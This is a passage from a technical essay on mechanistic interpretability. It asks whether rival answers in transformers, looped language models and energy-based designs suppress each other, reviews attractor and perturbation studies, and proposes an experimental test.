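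A value can also stay the same across layers while its role changes. Suppose a direction at layer 10 represents the answer "Apple". If the same rival is present at layer 20, raising the value along that direction there should still favour "Apple". If later layers represent the answer along another direction, the experimenter has to find that direction and show that the value carries over from the old one.

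In a language model, both rivals must also be at the same position in the text. A quantity at the fifth word can lower one at the eighth word in a later layer, but the one at the eighth cannot lower the one at the fifth in any layer, because attention cannot reach later positions. Vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, usually have no such restriction, so any two patches can affect each other from one layer to the next.

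The accumulator's inputs also have to persist, because its units receive evidence at every step. Attention heads in successive layers could supply this evidence by attending to the same words again, or an early layer could store it elsewhere in the residual stream for later layers to use. If the evidence arrived only at the first layer, the activity of both units would soon decay.

### Different weights at every layer

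An unrolled recurrent network has the same weights in every layer because its layers are copies, whereas an ordinary transformer's weights differ from layer to layer. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) shows that a deep residual network, the type of image network that transformers took the residual stream from, is formally equivalent to a shallow recurrent one. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, the equivalence holds when certain weights are constrained to be identical. Networks trained with that constraint performed about as well as networks trained without it, but this doesn't mean that the unconstrained networks had learned to repeat the same computation in each layer.

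But mutual inhibition doesn't need identical weights. Suppose rival A starts at 2 and rival B at 1.5. Layer 5 subtracts half of A from B, which leaves B at 0.5. Layer 9 then subtracts half of B from A, which leaves A at 1.75. Without the subtraction at layer 5, B would have lowered A to 1.25. Each rival lowers the other, and B lowers A by less because A has already lowered B, so this single exchange meets all four conditions.

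It is a very limited form of mutual inhibition, though. If an experimenter weakens A at layer 7, B doesn't recover, because the only layer in which A suppresses B has already run. There is also no attractor, because the interaction doesn't repeat. If the weights were similar across many layers, A and B would interact by a stable rule, and the predictions of mutual inhibition about settling and entrenched winners would apply. Those predictions are what make it worth distinguishing from subtraction.

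Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested how much the layers of a trained vision transformer repeat one another. They grouped the layers of DINOv2, a widely used image model, into consecutive phases. They then trained a substitute, in which each phase repeatedly applies its own block of weights, to reproduce the original's internal state at every layer. A simple classifier trained on the original's features reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the substitute's features reached 81.2% with two blocks, or 96% of the original's accuracy, and 83.0% with three.

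The substitute matched the original less closely on labelling every part of a scene, where two blocks achieved 83% of the original's score. The substitute's blocks also receive a signal that identifies the layer they are replacing, so they don't apply exactly the same rule each time. In a test with three blocks, adding this signal raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The method reproduced untrained networks even better than trained ones, so some of the similarity between layers must come from the architecture rather than from training.

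These results make it plausible that a vision transformer applies nearly the same rule many times in one pass, but they don't show what the rule does. A block that doubled every number in the stream would be just as easy to reuse as one in which two quantities inhibited each other.

### Layers as time steps

The fourth condition requires the influence to unfold over steps, and computational order seems to be enough to meet it. Layers run in a fixed order, and each later layer works with what the earlier ones have left. How long a layer takes to run doesn't affect the result. The same is true of a computer simulation of Wang's network, which calculates one state after another, and few people would deny that its two groups of neurons inhibit each other.

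A single forward pass, however, has no direct equivalent of the evidence about how long people take to decide. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that a recurrent network can run longer on a difficult image and stop once its confidence is high enough, while a feedforward network always performs the same number of steps. A forward pass is more like an experiment in which the viewer must answer when a signal is given.

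A forward pass also has few steps. Farid puts the number at between 6 and about 100 layers and argues that terms such as "attractor", which describe long-run behaviour, need finite versions for transformers. Whether rivals have time to settle depends on how much each layer changes them. In the unrolled accumulator, both units come within 0.07 of their resting values after three layers. If each step were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the difference between the units would get only 46% of the way to its final value in the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and 81% in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

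Steps can also be too large for the units to settle. With a step of 1 and no floor, the same two units alternate forever between (2, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). But settling isn't one of the four conditions, so the units have inhibited each other even if they are still changing when the last layer runs.

### Returning after a push

Most studies that treat layers as time steps have looked for attractors. They push the stream away from its usual path and check whether it returns. This tests for attraction to a state, which can occur without mutual inhibition. For example, a single quantity that follows the rule "next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.5" converges to 1 from any starting point. Conversely, when leak and inhibition are equal, two accumulators inhibit each other, but the difference between them doesn't return to any particular value.

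Fernando and Guitchounts displaced the stream in Llama 3.1 8B to each point on a grid in the plane of the two directions along which it varied most. They then followed its path through the next 12 attention and MLP steps. In the preprint, they report that the stream recovered fairly well from displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. Displacements at layer 0 often left it far from its usual path, and those at layer 31 did so even more. In a later conference version, they report a pull towards the initial state at layers 0 and 7, and movement in other directions after displacements at later layers.

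Layer 7 is the only one for which both versions report a return. The method also rebuilt the whole vector from two coordinates and an average, which erased nearly everything else the model had stored there. The authors suggest that smaller changes might be more realistic. Because they tracked one point in a plane, the experiment could not show whether any quantity in the stream was suppressing another.

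Smaller changes give clearer evidence of attraction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the stream slightly at layer 2 of six language models and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle. The models were more sensitive to directions that represented a concept, such as wealth or gender, than to mixtures of two such directions.

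That last result can arise without two concepts weakening each other. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted curve implies that a push split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to be about 6% larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. The curve's formula contains no interaction between the directions. It raises the push along each direction to a power of 2.4 and adds the results. Splitting a push in two makes each part smaller, and the power reduces small values disproportionately. We would expect this if the model corrected small errors along each direction separately.

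Another pattern resembles a contest when researchers gradually move the residual stream from its state on one prompt to its state on another. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the output hardly changes at first, then switches abruptly to the one for the second prompt. The boundaries are sharper in larger models and after more training, and are absent in randomly initialised models. Two valleys separated by a ridge would produce such a switch, but so would a softmax. Suppose neither answer inhibits the other, and the second answer's logit minus the first's is 20 × (*t* − 0.5), where *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The second answer's probability is then 0.2% at *t* = 0.2, 12% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.6.

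Jacobs and colleagues found that in vision transformers, the vectors for images of the same class ended up pointing in similar directions. When they perturbed a vector, its direction moved back towards the original one. They measured direction because the vectors grow longer with depth. This growth could explain part of the return. If a vector has length 10 and we add a sideways push of length 1, its direction changes by 5.7 degrees. If later layers extend the original vector to length 40 and leave the push alone, the angle shrinks to 1.4 degrees without any correction.

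### Stopping attention partway through

Nishikawa and colleagues come closer to the question of rivalry, because they interpret the early layers of Pythia-410M as a stage of "competition among multiple candidate regions", where a region is a set of states that lead to the same output. In their main experiment, they switched off the attention output at every position except the last, from a chosen layer to the end of the model, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at two of the affected positions in one prompt. The predictions generally changed less when the intervention began at a later layer. In their interpretation, attention selects a region in the early layers, and the MLPs then refine the state within it.

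Plain addition would produce a similar decline. If attention in each of the 24 layers added 0.1 to the leading token's margin, switching it off from the first layer would reduce the margin by 2.4, and switching it off in only the last six layers would reduce it by 0.6. The experiment measured the gap between the two highest logits and the spread of the probabilities, neither of which shows what happens to each candidate separately. Nishikawa and colleagues didn't weaken one candidate to see whether another grew stronger, and they say that their regions are not attractors in the strict sense.

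### Tokens that gather into clusters

A separate body of theory treats the vectors at different positions as particles that move as they pass through the layers. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) analyses a model in which each particle sits on a sphere and moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, with more weight on those that point in a similar direction. The particles all end up at one point from almost any starting arrangement, but they can first spend a very long time in several clusters.

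Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, show when such clusters last. If the particles in a cluster are more similar to one another than to those in any other cluster, attention between clusters becomes exponentially small as the number of dimensions grows. For example, if two clusters of equal size have a similarity 0.5 below a perfect match and the sharpness of attention is 1, a particle gives the other cluster about 2% of its attention with 64 dimensions and about a ten-millionth with 1,024.

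Gao and colleagues describe attention between clusters as "suppressed". The clusters persist because they have almost stopped affecting each other, which is close to the opposite of mutual inhibition. If we removed one cluster, the particles in the other would stay where they were. Within a cluster, the particles attract one another.

Rigollet also leaves out much of what a language model does, including the MLPs and the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) prove that a strong enough MLP with a single neuron can drive the particles as close as we like to any chosen point, whatever the attention weights. In the deployed models they examined, the MLPs of some layers exceeded the required strength in places, and those of later layers fell below it.

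Measurements of trained models are mixed. Rigollet reproduces data from the language model ALBERT in which the vectors become more alike with depth. Farid measured alignment in GPT-2 on a scale where 1 means all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so training had removed the steady movement towards a cluster.

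### A test in both directions

None of these experiments weakened each of two rivals in turn and measured the effect on the other, and neither did two studies that set out to examine competition inside language models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), one of the two, describes circuits for reasoning and for copying as competitors. Where the model had answered wrongly, strengthening the reasoning circuit while weakening the copying circuit consistently produced the right answer. Because the experiment changed both circuits at once and used the model's answer as evidence, two circuits that pushed the output in opposite directions without inhibiting each other would have given the same result.

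Harshavardhan's steering experiment had the same flaw. The study already had most of the tools for a better experiment, including autoencoders for every second layer of Gemma-2-2B from 0 to 24. One obstacle is that each autoencoder has its own set of features, so an experimenter would have to establish which feature at layer 12 continues a given feature from layer 10.

A decisive test would adapt the release test to quantities in the stream. For example, given the prompt with the false statement that Google developed the iPhone, the model might represent "Apple" and "Google" along two directions at the last position.

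1. Find a direction for each answer at several successive layers, and check that raising the value along it favours that answer at each of them.
2. Run the prompt normally and record both values at every layer.
3. Run it again, lower the "Apple" value at one layer without changing the "Google" value there, and record the "Google" value at later layers.
4. Repeat the procedure with the roles reversed.

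If the answers inhibit each other, each value should rise after the other falls. The unrolled accumulator shows what to expect when the experimenter sets one unit to zero at layer 3 and then lets the network run:

| Intervention at layer 3 | Units at layer 3 | Units at layer 4 | Units at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.188, 0.313 | 1.219, 0.281 | 1.234, 0.266 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | 0, 0.313 | 0.922, 0.578 | 1.086, 0.414 |
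| Unit 2 set to zero | 1.188, 0 | 1.297, 0.203 | 1.273, 0.227 |

Silencing unit 1 raises unit 2 by 0.30 at layer 4, and silencing unit 2 raises unit 1 by 0.08. Both effects halve by layer 5 because the silenced unit is already recovering, so an experimenter who looked only at the last layer of a deep model could miss them. Holding the silenced unit at zero in every later layer would make the effects last, and the other unit would then approach the same value as in the original accumulator.

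A false positive could occur if the two directions overlap, because lowering one value would immediately change the other. With a cosine of −0.3 between them, removing 2 units along the "Apple" direction raises the reading along the "Google" direction by 0.6, before any later layer has run. Rescaling could also produce a false positive. Components read a rescaled copy of the stream, so shrinking one part of it enlarges everything else they read. The experimenter could check for this by tracking a quantity unrelated to the question, such as the tense of the verb, which rescaling would affect but rivalry would not. A third company would be a poor control because it might also be a rival.

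The size of the change also matters. Models absorb small disturbances in early layers well, so a slight reduction might disappear before it could release anything, while a very large one could put the stream in a state that never occurs in normal use. Trying several sizes, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their doses, would show whether one value rises in proportion as the other falls.

For very small changes, researchers can calculate the effects instead of running the model many times. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For the unrolled accumulator it is

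| | Effect of unit 1 | Effect of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On unit 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| On unit 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The two negative entries are the mutual inhibition. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) analyses the Jacobians of language models through their eigenvalues, the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks certain directions. Eigenvalues alone can't show whether two quantities inhibit each other. The accumulator's eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, but a system of two unconnected quantities, one that halves at every layer and one that vanishes, has the same eigenvalues. To identify mutual inhibition, researchers would need the Jacobian's entries for the two directions that represent the answers.

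Failing to find release at one layer would not rule out mutual inhibition, since it might occur earlier or later. The experimenter would have to repeat the test from several starting layers. If "Google" rose when "Apple" fell, but "Apple" never rose when "Google" fell from any starting layer, the result would be one-way suppression between two lasting quantities, like the suppression researchers have already found between components.

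## Do repeated passes change the answer?

In a single forward pass, rivals have at most about a hundred layers in which to interact. A transformer can gain more steps by writing a token and running again on the longer text. In some designs, it can also run the same layers many times before it writes anything. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer (2026)* notes that generated tokens lengthen the text the model has to process, while repeated layers don't.

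### Writing one token at a time

After each forward pass, a language model samples a token and adds it to the text, which becomes the input to the next pass. The model also keeps the keys and values that its attention heads computed at earlier positions, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In the essay *Solving the Loop*, Stafiniak and the AI model Claude call this store "a transcript that only grows". Existing entries never change, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. A model that has written "London" can add "sorry, I meant Paris", but "London" stays in the text and everything stored at its position stays the same.

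Sampling also reduces a set of probabilities to one token. If "London" beats "Paris" by 51% to 49%, the next pass receives the same token as if it had won by 99% to 1%. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) consider it wasteful that a model's reasoning must be "projected down to a single verbalized next token". A trace of "Paris" may remain in the stored keys and values, where later positions can read it. But the chosen token has the same effect whatever its winning margin, whereas in mutual inhibition a stronger rival suppresses more.

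Suppose a user asks for "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with every "star" changed to "fish". The model writes "Twinkle, twinkle, little fish", continues with the next three lines, and then ends with "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". Addition explains this reversal as well as the idea that the instruction suppressed "star" until habit overcame it. Say the instruction puts the logit of "fish" 1 above that of "star", which gives "fish" a 73% chance the first time. By the last line, the earlier "fish" has added 1 to this lead, but each of the three familiar lines has subtracted 1. "Star" is now ahead by 1, so "fish" has a 27% chance. Strong mutual inhibition would have made the reversal harder, because the early lead of "fish" would have suppressed "star".

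Generated text can also reinforce a line of response. *Circular Reasoning (2026)* finds that when reasoning models get stuck in loops, their ideas start to repeat before their wording does. This could be self-excitation, in which a line of response strengthens itself without weakening any other. With only two options, self-excitation and inhibition can produce the same probabilities. Starting from equal logits, raising one by 1 gives the same 73% and 27% as lowering the other by 1.

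The two cases have opposite effects on a third, unrelated option. If three options start at 33% each, raising the first one's logit by 1 reduces the third to 21%, while lowering the second one's logit by 1 raises the third to 42%. An experimenter could therefore replace the word "fish" in the text with a neutral word and check whether "star" gains on unrelated words as well as on "fish".

### Carry-over in a Stroop task

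People tend to do better on a conflicting Stroop item when it follows another conflicting one, an effect called conflict adaptation. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 models for this effect. Each image showed two colour words, and the model had to name the ink colour of each in order. When the second word conflicted with its ink, 12 models gave the correct second colour a higher log-probability if the first word had also conflicted. The other model named every colour correctly, so the task was probably too easy for it to show the effect.

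The correct answer's probability would rise whether the first conflict had strengthened the ink colour, weakened the written word or done both. It could also rise because the first answer made the task clearer, as Hu acknowledges. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both word reading and ink naming. If the first word is "red" in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only ink naming, so the model's own text then contains an unambiguous example of the task. Both words are in the same image, so the first could also affect the second independently of the first answer. Replacing that answer with a neutral word while keeping the image the same would show how much of the effect depends on the text.

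Hu also switched off a group of features in layers 24 and 25 of one model, InternVL 3.5 4B. These features were more active when both words conflicted.

| First word | Errors on a conflicting second word | Errors with the features off |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicts with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The features help the model name the ink when the word disagrees. But the advantage of a preceding conflict grew from 15 to 38 percentage points without them, so they can't be its only source. The experiment did not measure whether the written word's representation became more active once the features were off. The model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour, which suggests a more general disruption. Even in people, conflict adaptation need not involve mutual inhibition, since the monitor that Botvinick and colleagues proposed would produce it by triggering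 more control.

### Running the same layers again

Looped, or recurrent-depth, models repeat some of their layers within a pass. Geiping and colleagues built one called Huginn. Its first two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the probabilities. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block starts from random numbers and receives the encoded text on every loop, much as the leaky competing accumulator receives its inputs at every step. Repetition changes the answers. On a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and about 35% with 32, under the stricter of two scoring methods.

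Looping also lets later components affect earlier ones, because the early heads in the block can read what the late heads wrote on the previous loop. The unrolled graph still has no cycles, but the copies of the block share their weights, so it is reasonable to treat a head as the same component on every loop.

This feedback need not be mutual inhibition. Suppose a block contained a copying head followed by a copy-suppressing head like GPT-2's head 10.7. The copying head would make the suppressor more active, and the suppressor might make the copying head less active on the next loop. Similarly, heat from a boiler causes a thermostat to switch the boiler off. Silencing the copying head would still make the suppressor less active, whereas silencing one of two mutually inhibiting heads would release the other.

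### Do the states settle?

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for up to 128 loops. In three of them, including Huginn, each layer in the block quickly came to produce the same state on every loop, although the states differed from layer to layer. The fourth, Ouro, behaved differently, and its states kept drifting. Its developers had trained it with only four loops, and its block does not receive the text again on each loop.

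Geiping and colleagues noticed that the states of some tokens in Huginn circled indefinitely or drifted in one direction. Blayney and colleagues later classified only about 0.02% of tokens in maths problems this way, or 0.14% after a long system prompt, though these figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

Circling is not a sign of mutual inhibition either. Suppose two quantities keep fractions *a* and *d* of their own values at each step, and lower each other by *b* and *c* per unit. The eigenvalues of this update are

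½ [*a* + *d* ± √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)]

Circling requires the square root of a negative number, which can't occur when *b* and *c* are both positive. Two mutually inhibiting quantities can therefore only approach their resting values, move away from them, or jump from one side to the other. Circling can occur when one quantity excites a second that inhibits the first, as with the copying head and its suppressor.

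Leakage can make a looped model settle without any rivalry, because it shrinks every part of the state by the same factor. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number set how much of the state carried over directly to the next loop. At 0.25, the state remained stable well beyond the 16 loops allowed in training, but at 1 it kept growing and predictions got worse.

If rival answers suppressed each other over many loops until only one remained active, we would expect the output probabilities to become more concentrated with each loop. Blayney and colleagues found no meaningful increase in concentration. This is weak evidence against a long winner-take-all contest, but it doesn't rule out a contest that finishes within the first loop or one that leaves both answers active.

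In some models, looping may do little to change the answer. The models in *Solve the Loop (2026)* make an initial guess with ordinary layers, then refine it in a loop until it stops changing. Stafiniak and Claude report that during training the initial guess moved so close to the final state that most of the refinement became unnecessary. Any competition between answers in such a model would probably happen before the loop begins.

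### Do different starting states end differently?

Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from several random states and saw the same behaviour each time. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a looped model ends in the same state from any start if its update always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed fraction. Two accumulators that inhibit each other still meet this condition if they have a strong leak, but a winner-take-all pair does not, because it has two attractors.

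But random starts are a poor way to look for a second attractor. In the earlier winner-take-all example, the unit with the weaker input won only if it started more than 1 ahead. Random states that favour neither answer would rarely give it such a lead. A better test would start the loops from a state that had already settled on the other answer. Huginn normally gives each new token a fresh random start, but Geiping and colleagues also tried starting from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops on average. The same technique could show whether an earlier winner persists after the evidence changes.

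Small puzzle-solving models do end in different states depending on where they start. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied a model that solves Sudokus by repeatedly updating its state. For one puzzle, they mapped a plane of starting states and found two "rival attractors", one correct and one wrong. The model solved the puzzle in one or two rounds when it started closer to the correct attractor, but when it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for many rounds, sometimes permanently. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) ran a similar model from 512 random starts per puzzle and also found puzzles with both correct and false attractors. Extra loops don't correct a run that has settled on a false solution, but restarting from another random state can.

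The rivals in these studies are final states of the whole network, which can't be in both at once, so neither can suppress the other. Even a single quantity can have two attractors. Under the rule "next *x* = 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³", *x* approaches 1 from a small positive start and −1 from a small negative one. An experimenter could look for mutual inhibition in a Sudoku model by measuring how strongly it represents 4 and 7 as candidates for the same cell, weakening one representation and checking whether the other gets stronger. Ren and Liu mapped the boundary between the attractors but did not run this kind of test.

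### Descending an energy function

Some designs repeat an update that moves the state downhill on an energy function, a formula that assigns a number to every state. Away from its floor at zero, the leaky competing accumulator does this too. Its energy is

*E* = ½*k*(*y*₁² + *y*₂²) + *w y*₁*y*₂ − *I*₁*y*₁ − *I*₂*y*₂

The slope of *E* with respect to *y*₁ is *k y*₁ + *w y*₂ − *I*₁. Moving against that slope gives the original equation for unit 1, and the same step gives unit 2's. The inhibition comes from the term *w y*₁*y*₂ in *E*, which has the same form as Botvinick and colleagues' conflict score. This term contributes to both slopes, so each unit inhibits the other with equal strength. Therefore, when units follow an energy function, if one affects another, the second also affects the first.

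A falling energy doesn't show that the units interact, though. With *k* = 1.5, *w* = 0.5 and inputs of 2 and 1, the accumulator's energy falls from 0 to about −1.38 as the units settle. If we remove the inhibition (*w* = 0), it still falls, from 0 to about −1.67.

*Hyper-SET* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2026) designs a transformer layer around an energy function with two parts. Reducing the first pushes the token vectors toward different directions, and reducing the second aligns each vector with directions the model has learned. On Sudoku, the total energy fell over the 24 iterations used in training and kept falling when the researchers ran up to 48. The share of puzzles solved rose from 54.7% to 57.2%. The design didn't guarantee that the energy would fall, because the model learned its own step sizes and nothing forced them to be positive.

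Of these designs, this one comes closest to building in mutual inhibition. The model rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so pushing two of them apart changes their directions without making either weaker overall, though it could still weaken something they share. For example, two cells in the same row of a Sudoku can't both be 7. If their vectors both lean towards 7, pushing them apart might make each cell less likely to be a 7. Hu, Zou and Xu tracked the energy, the angles between vectors and the accuracy, but not whether making a 7 less likely in one cell made it more likely in the other.

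Mutual inhibition also requires every token to attend to every other, which suits puzzles and images. In a language model that generates text, two rivals could inhibit each other only if they were at the same position, however many loops the model runs.

### Testing rivals across loops

None of these studies weakened each of two candidate answers in turn and measured the effect on the other in later loops. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models (2026)* follows answers from loop to loop, but it compares them with each other, and a growing gap doesn't show whether the losing answer has weakened. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think (2026)* disturbed an oscillation in the model's state at the start, which changed how long the state took to settle, much as a model of local coupling predicted. This is evidence that parts of the state interact, but not that two answers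 suppress each other.

| Condition | Token-by-token generation | Looped layers | Descent on an energy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states | Still to show for each line of response | Still to show for each answer | Still to show for each candidate |
| Lowers the other's state | Still to show | Still to show | Only if the energy contains a suitable term |
| Both ways | Possible over several tokens | Possible between quantities at one position | Built into any interaction in the energy |
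| Over steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A looped model that settles would be convenient for running the release test both ways. Every loop uses the same weights, so directions found for "Apple" and "Google" on one loop are more likely to work on the next. The experimenter would have to keep "Apple" low on every loop, because the block receives the text again each time and could rebuild "Apple" before "Google" changed in response.
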